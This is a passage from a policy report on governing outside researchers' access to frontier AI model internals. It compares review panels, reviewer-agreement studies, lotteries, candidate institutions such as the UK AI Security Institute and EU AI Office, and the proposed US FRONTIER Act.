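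The panel should refuse the application as written and invite a narrower one. Under the narrower one, the start-up would develop its software on open-weight models, then send it to run alongside the frontier model on the developer's machines. A third party would choose the test cases, including some unlike anything in the software's training. The start-up would commit beforehand to publishing the software's false alarms as well as its correct detections, and a comparison of its results with those of a simple program that reads only the model's replies.

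Ownership is harder to settle here than in the other two cases. Fitting the software to the frontier model would produce settings that contain information about the model's internals, so those settings should stay on the developer's machines. The start-up would keep its original code and its scores. It may object because it would have nothing to sell to that developer's customers, but the developer could license the fitted version if it works.

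Some members would say this project is product testing and the developer should hire the start-up. Others would reply that a commercial contract might let the developer hide a bad result, whereas the panel can require publication. A member worried about rivals might exclude any firm in which another developer holds shares. That seems too strict if the firm never sees the activations.

### Would another panel decide the same way?

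*TASTE* is the closest test of whether experts agree about this kind of research. In the paper, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher and a colleague preferred the same one of two proposals 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these judgements made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

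The published benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's choices 77% of the time. This estimate covers the clearest cases, so it is little guide to the close ones that a panel would argue over. They report in their summary of the work that agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

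Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would not have resolved the 23% of cases where they had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% where they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, according to a calculation by a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. A real panel would spend longer, which might improve agreement. But the ten researchers came from only two organisations, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

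AI reviewers would not solve the problem yet. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs, only narrowly better than chance. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and with so few pairs, none of their scores was distinguishable from guessing.

AI models do much better at designing experiments than at choosing research questions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing power they needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, though the margin of error was wide. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better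 questions. A panel could sensibly use a model to look for flaws in a plan, but not to decide which plan matters most.

### What conferences and funders have learned

In 2014 the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS tested how consistently whole committees decide by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees working independently. They reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Because each committee accepted less than a quarter of its papers, each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have rejected more than three quarters, so the two agreed only somewhat more than they would have by chance. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted list would again have changed with a different committee.

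Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at picking out good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the finding is consistent with the committees' decisions.

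In a 2018 *PNAS* paper, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's grant review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Sixteen of the applications had won funding at the first attempt and nine only after revision. Two reviewers who scored the same application agreed no more than two who scored different ones.

Critics pointed out that agreement between reviewers will look low when all the applications are fairly strong, because there is little real difference to detect. This is a fair objection to concluding that grant review is worthless. But a panel that has already removed the weak and dangerous projects and wants to rank the rest would face the same problem.

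None of these experiments asked reviewers to judge hazard, so they don't show that a panel would agree about it, though there are reasons to expect more agreement. A good application can answer questions that are mostly factual, such as whether a project will create an altered model or whether anything will leave the developer's machines. It is much less certain how likely misuse is, or how much a published method would help an attacker. A panel can allow for this uncertainty by requiring further review whenever one qualified member gives a specific reason to fear serious harm, while letting a majority settle questions of merit. Members should have to put the reason in writing, because otherwise claiming a hazard will become an easy way to block a critic.

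### A threshold, and then a draw

If experts can recognise bad projects but not rank good ones, the panel should set a minimum standard and approve everything that meets it. Choosing only the best proposals would require more precision than reviewers have. It would also leave more room for bias, because when two good projects score almost equally, a member who dislikes one team can tip the result without anyone else noticing, and perhaps without realising it.

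A threshold is enough only if developers can host every project that passes. They will probably have too few staff and machines for that, and a lottery among the passing projects is then fairer than a ranking. If 30 projects passed and a developer could host ten, its harshest critic would have the same one-in-three chance as its friends. Outsiders could watch the draw and later compare what the winners and losers published, which would show how much access to the model contributes to research.

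New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to choose among eligible applications for its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% of respondents accepted random selection for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported using it for other grants.

A draw may pass over an outstanding proposal in favour of an adequate one. This would be a serious loss if panels could recognise the outstanding proposal, and sometimes they can. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed most when they were confident and saw a large difference. A panel could therefore exempt a very small number of projects from the draw if nearly all its members independently gave them top scores.

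A lottery might also attract hasty applications, since an adequate proposal would have the same chance as a polished one. Limiting each team to one application per round would reduce this.

Bias could still affect which projects pass the threshold. If a panel kept failing critical projects on feasibility, they would never reach the draw. Publishing the reasons for each failure would help, and so would sending a sample of applications to a second panel, as the conference did in 2014.

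A draw does not suit pre-release tests, which cannot wait for the next round. SecureBio reported its first findings four days after it got access. Developers and evaluators need to agree on terms for these tests beforehand, so that the panel approves the evaluator's methods once and checks afterwards that the evaluator followed them.

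## Which institution could approve access to frontier model weights?

As of early December 2026, no institution decides which outside researchers may study the internals of frontier models. Developers set access standards ad hoc and apply different ones to different groups, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June. Some governments can obtain access for their own testers or for experts they appoint, but a university team with its own research question can apply only to the developer.

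A panel like the one in the invented cases would therefore need a home. The record of data access suggests six conditions for any institution that offered one:

- It should be independent of the developer. Facebook both accused the Ad Observatory's researchers and ruled on the accusation.
- It needs people who can judge a proposal about activations or fine-tuning.
- It must be able to keep secrets, because nobody can recall stolen weights.
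- It needs legal power to make a developer comply. Outsiders chose Social Science One's researchers, but Facebook still kept them waiting for data.
- It should publish its decisions and reasons, including refusals.
- It should offer an appeal on the substance of a decision. The UK's Research Accreditation Panel hears appeals only about errors in the process.

No existing or proposed body clearly meets all six. The ratings below are rough judgements, and those for proposed bodies depend heavily on how the bodies are designed.

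| Candidate | Independent of developers | Can judge research | Can keep secrets | Can compel access | Publishes decisions | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | No | Yes | Yes | Own the models | Rarely | No |
| Industry standards body | No | Yes | Yes | Needs a law | Undecided | Undecided |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
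| EU AI Office | Yes | Partly | Yes | For its own checks | Partly | From developers |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Research funders | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | On procedure |
| Independent intermediary | Yes | Depends on staff | Untested | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| New statutory panel | Yes | Depends on members | Untested | If the law allows | If the law requires | If the law allows |

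### Developers and an industry body

Developers know their models better than anyone and already guard the weights. They need no new law, because they own the models and can admit people by contract. But they are not independent. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, draws on a review of six developers and interviews with outside researchers. It concludes that developers can favour research that fits their priorities or threatens their business less. This can happen without any wish to silence critics, since busy staff will prefer to host projects they find useful.

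In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide alternative, a US-led standards body that would test advanced models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September.

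FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees and fines from the firms it regulates. It can enforce its rules because American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and a broker it expels can lose its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and hears appeals from its decisions. Without a similar law, an AI body could do little to a developer that was willing to leave.

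An industry body could still give outside researchers access to information once it is stale. FINRA, for example, sells universities old records of bond trades with the dealers' names replaced by codes. But a panel of rival developers would share an interest in rejecting some projects, such as a study that could show a safeguard they all rely on does not work.

### Government testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It also funds outside research, so it has experience judging proposals. No Act of Parliament lets it demand a model, and a developer could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

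The Institute would also have a conflict of interest if it approved outside projects, because it tests the same models and an outside researcher might want to show that it had missed something. Scientists who control access to their own study data have a similar conflict.

The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

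In October a White House official told the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

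Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but the centre publishes so little that outsiders could hardly tell.

CAISSI would be a poor choice to approve independent research even if the new arrangement proved harmless. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. By May it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It therefore cannot compel access, and it depends on the goodwill of companies that might object to a critical study.

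### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any candidate. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

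The Commission could appoint a university scientist as an expert, but she would be answering the Commission's question and could not apply with her own. The Act gives scientists whom the Commission does not appoint no way to challenge its choice, while the developer has procedural rights and can go to court.

The Office's role as a regulator is also a disadvantage. RUSI reports that it makes developers reluctant to give the Office access. If the Office also placed academics inside companies, engineers might treat every visiting scientist as an inspector, with some reason, because the scientist's findings could lead to a fine.

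The Office is still building its expertise. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes and classed the Office's role as "execution without design" because it ran tests that others had devised. Three tests are weak evidence of what its staff could do, but they give little reason to trust the Office to choose research projects.

### Bodies that know research but lack power

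The AI Evaluator Forum's member organisations understand frontier models and have written a standard for evaluations and conditions for embedding evaluators. But the Forum has no power to obtain access for anyone, and its standard, AEF-1, assumes that the evaluator already has access, as Adan and colleagues point out. The Forum's members would also compete with many applicants for the same places. They would make good reviewers for some projects if they stepped aside when a rival applied.

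Research funders have decades of experience with peer review, conflicts of interest and grant reporting. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF, the service that lets researchers experiment on open models, and leads the American pilot that allocates computing time. Neither scheme can make a developer open a closed model. Funders influence developers mainly through money, which was not enough to get Social Science One's data released on time.

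Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create a researcher access programme with an independent intermediary between researchers and developers. They addressed this recommendation to governments and their other seven to companies. They thought some of their proposals would probably need policy intervention. The intermediary could be a charity, a university consortium or a new public body. Developers would no longer control which researchers get access, but without legal backing for the intermediary, they could still withhold the model.

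A statutory panel would be an intermediary with legal authority. It could follow the UK's Research Accreditation Panel in publishing its criteria and including both officials and independent researchers. But data owners in the UK can still block a project that the panel approves, so a panel for AI models would also need a law that makes companies comply, like the EU's for social media platforms.

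Such a law would have the most force in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Another country could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might respond by releasing its models there late or not at all. That would be costly in the EU, which is a large market, and less costly in Britain. Developers with the most to hide might also be the most willing to withhold their models.

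### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal for giving outsiders legal access. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill draws on a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan had already released.

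The bill's strictest rules cover developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation to continuously assess whether the company was doing enough to prevent catastrophes. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these verifiers.

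To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Accenture, which sells Claude-based services with Anthropic, would struggle to do that. Regulators would have to decide whether METR's free use of developers' models counted against its independence. Developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, so verifiers would still have an incentive to please them.

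Verifiers would get the unredacted records and the access to staff and systems that they reasonably needed. The bill does not specify access to weights or activations, so a verifier would have to argue that it could not do its job without them. The company could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored, and it would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its duties. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report before the government saw it.

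The rules on publication are better than those METR worked under at Anthropic. The company would publish the report, cutting material only to protect listed interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and would have to describe and justify the cuts. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a cut too broad, the Under Secretary could read the full text privately and rule within 30 days. Scientists and journalists could not ask for this review. The listed interests also include the company's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which many safety researchers would most like to read about.

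OpenAI backs the bill, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht.

### Auditors gain more than academics

The FRONTIER Act would do little for academic researchers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists no right for them to apply for access. The verifiers' task is also narrow, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A study of how models represent other people's beliefs would fall well outside that task.

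Academics might benefit indirectly in two ways. A verifier could subcontract part of its work to specialists, so a university laboratory that studies deception might get to work inside a developer. The laboratory would have to follow the verifier's rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and work on the verifier's question. Also, under the bill, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore let researchers evaluate an unreleased model without publishing the report that the bill requires at deployment.

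Other parts of the bill could make access harder. A developer would have to report theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours, which might make it warier of admitting outsiders. Verifiers' reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so researchers could not obtain the full versions that way. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a state law giving scientists access to check for such risks, though the courts would probably have to decide.

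Miranda Bogen, of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need other tools behind them, such as mandatory fixes for the problems they find. The bill would provide some of these tools by giving the company 14 days to respond to each report and letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Auditors need this kind of enforcement, while academics mostly need permission to work and freedom to publish, so a law could help one group without helping the other.

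Other proposals have the same gap. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have written CAISSI, then under an earlier name, into law and had it license the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to the new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, so the verifiers' regulator would not be very independent of the administration. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before models are released, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, but its programme would test models for the government and would not take applications from scientists.

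None of this seems close to becoming law. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

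### Political capture

One objection to any public gatekeeper is that politicians can capture it. CAISSI's new reporting line is one sign of this risk, and the NSF is a clearer example. In 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. A body that approved access to AI models could stop approving research on a topic just as quickly.

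On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of its own foreign employees. The government cited national security and a disputed security flaw. According to RUSI, Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because the order was difficult to comply with.

Fixed terms for members, published reasons and funding that does not depend on a minister's annual decision would make a panel harder to capture. Panels in several countries would also help, because one government could not control them all. But a government with power over the developer can overrule any panel. If a British panel had approved a British team to study Fable 5 in the spring, the team would still have lost its access in June.

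A shared standard could also protect the companies. RUSI argues that without one, each developer negotiates with the government alone and has little leverage to refuse. A company could more easily resist a demand to exclude certain scientists if it could point to published rules that its competitors also followed.

### Several panels, one security body

Another objection is that a single gatekeeper can shut out a whole line of research, even if it isn't corrupt. If its members all thought interpretability was a dead end, nobody could use a frontier model to show they were wrong. Harrington and Vermeulen warn against leaving external research to any one organisation, such as an AI safety institute. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding of their own.

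Several panels would give unfashionable projects a better chance of approval. If a sound but unusual project has a 40% chance at any one panel, the chance that at least one of three panels approves it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, provided they decide independently. Panels in a small field would share many opinions, so the real gain would be smaller. Researchers in countries without a panel might gain nothing unless panels elsewhere accepted foreign applicants.

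The same arithmetic makes dangerous projects more likely to be approved. If each panel wrongly approves a dangerous project 5% of the time, a project that can go to three panels has about a 14% chance of approval. An applicant whom one panel turned down as a security risk could apply to the next.

This is the best argument for separating project approval from security control. Several panels would judge each project's public benefit, its merit, and the least access needed to answer its question. Each developer would have one security body, which would set conditions such as which machines the work ran on, who could log in, and what could leave. Access to UK government data already works somewhat like this. The Research Accreditation Panel decides on projects, and ONS runs the secure service. If one panel refused a project on merit, another could still approve it, but every panel would see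 any finding that a project was dangerous.

The weaknesses of government testers matter less in the security role. The UK AI Security Institute can judge whether a login system is safe without being neutral about which scientific questions are interesting, and developers have already trusted it with unreleased models. CAISI could do the same job in the United States if its leadership became stable.

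A security body could still misuse its power by calling every inconvenient project a risk. It should therefore be able to object only on listed grounds and within a deadline. It should also have to propose a safer way to do the work, as platforms must under the EU's rules for social media data. It would give the panel its full reasons in confidence. Hurel and colleagues also argue that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations.

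The two jobs would sometimes overlap. If a biosecurity team wanted to fine-tune a model, the security body would control the altered weights, while a research panel would be better placed to decide what the team could publish. Both bodies would have to approve the project, so approval would take longer.

### Depending on goodwill

The hardest objection to answer is that a panel without legal power depends on the developer's goodwill. In the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Cotra still thought the published report was good, so a voluntary inquiry can produce useful work. But OpenAI set the inquiry's length and scope, and a company with more to hide could have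 set tighter limits or refused.

The complete solution is a law that requires the largest developers to host a set number of approved projects each year, or to object on grounds listed in the law. It could use the FRONTIER Act's size thresholds to define which companies it covers, and the Act's penalties to enforce the requirement. None of the American bills described here includes such a requirement.

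Until one does, developers could voluntarily accept projects chosen by an independent intermediary. They would sign the same public terms, jointly fund the intermediary, and let it publish every refusal to host a project it had approved. A developer could still refuse a project or leave the arrangement, but customers, journalists and legislators would know which project it had refused and the reason it gave.
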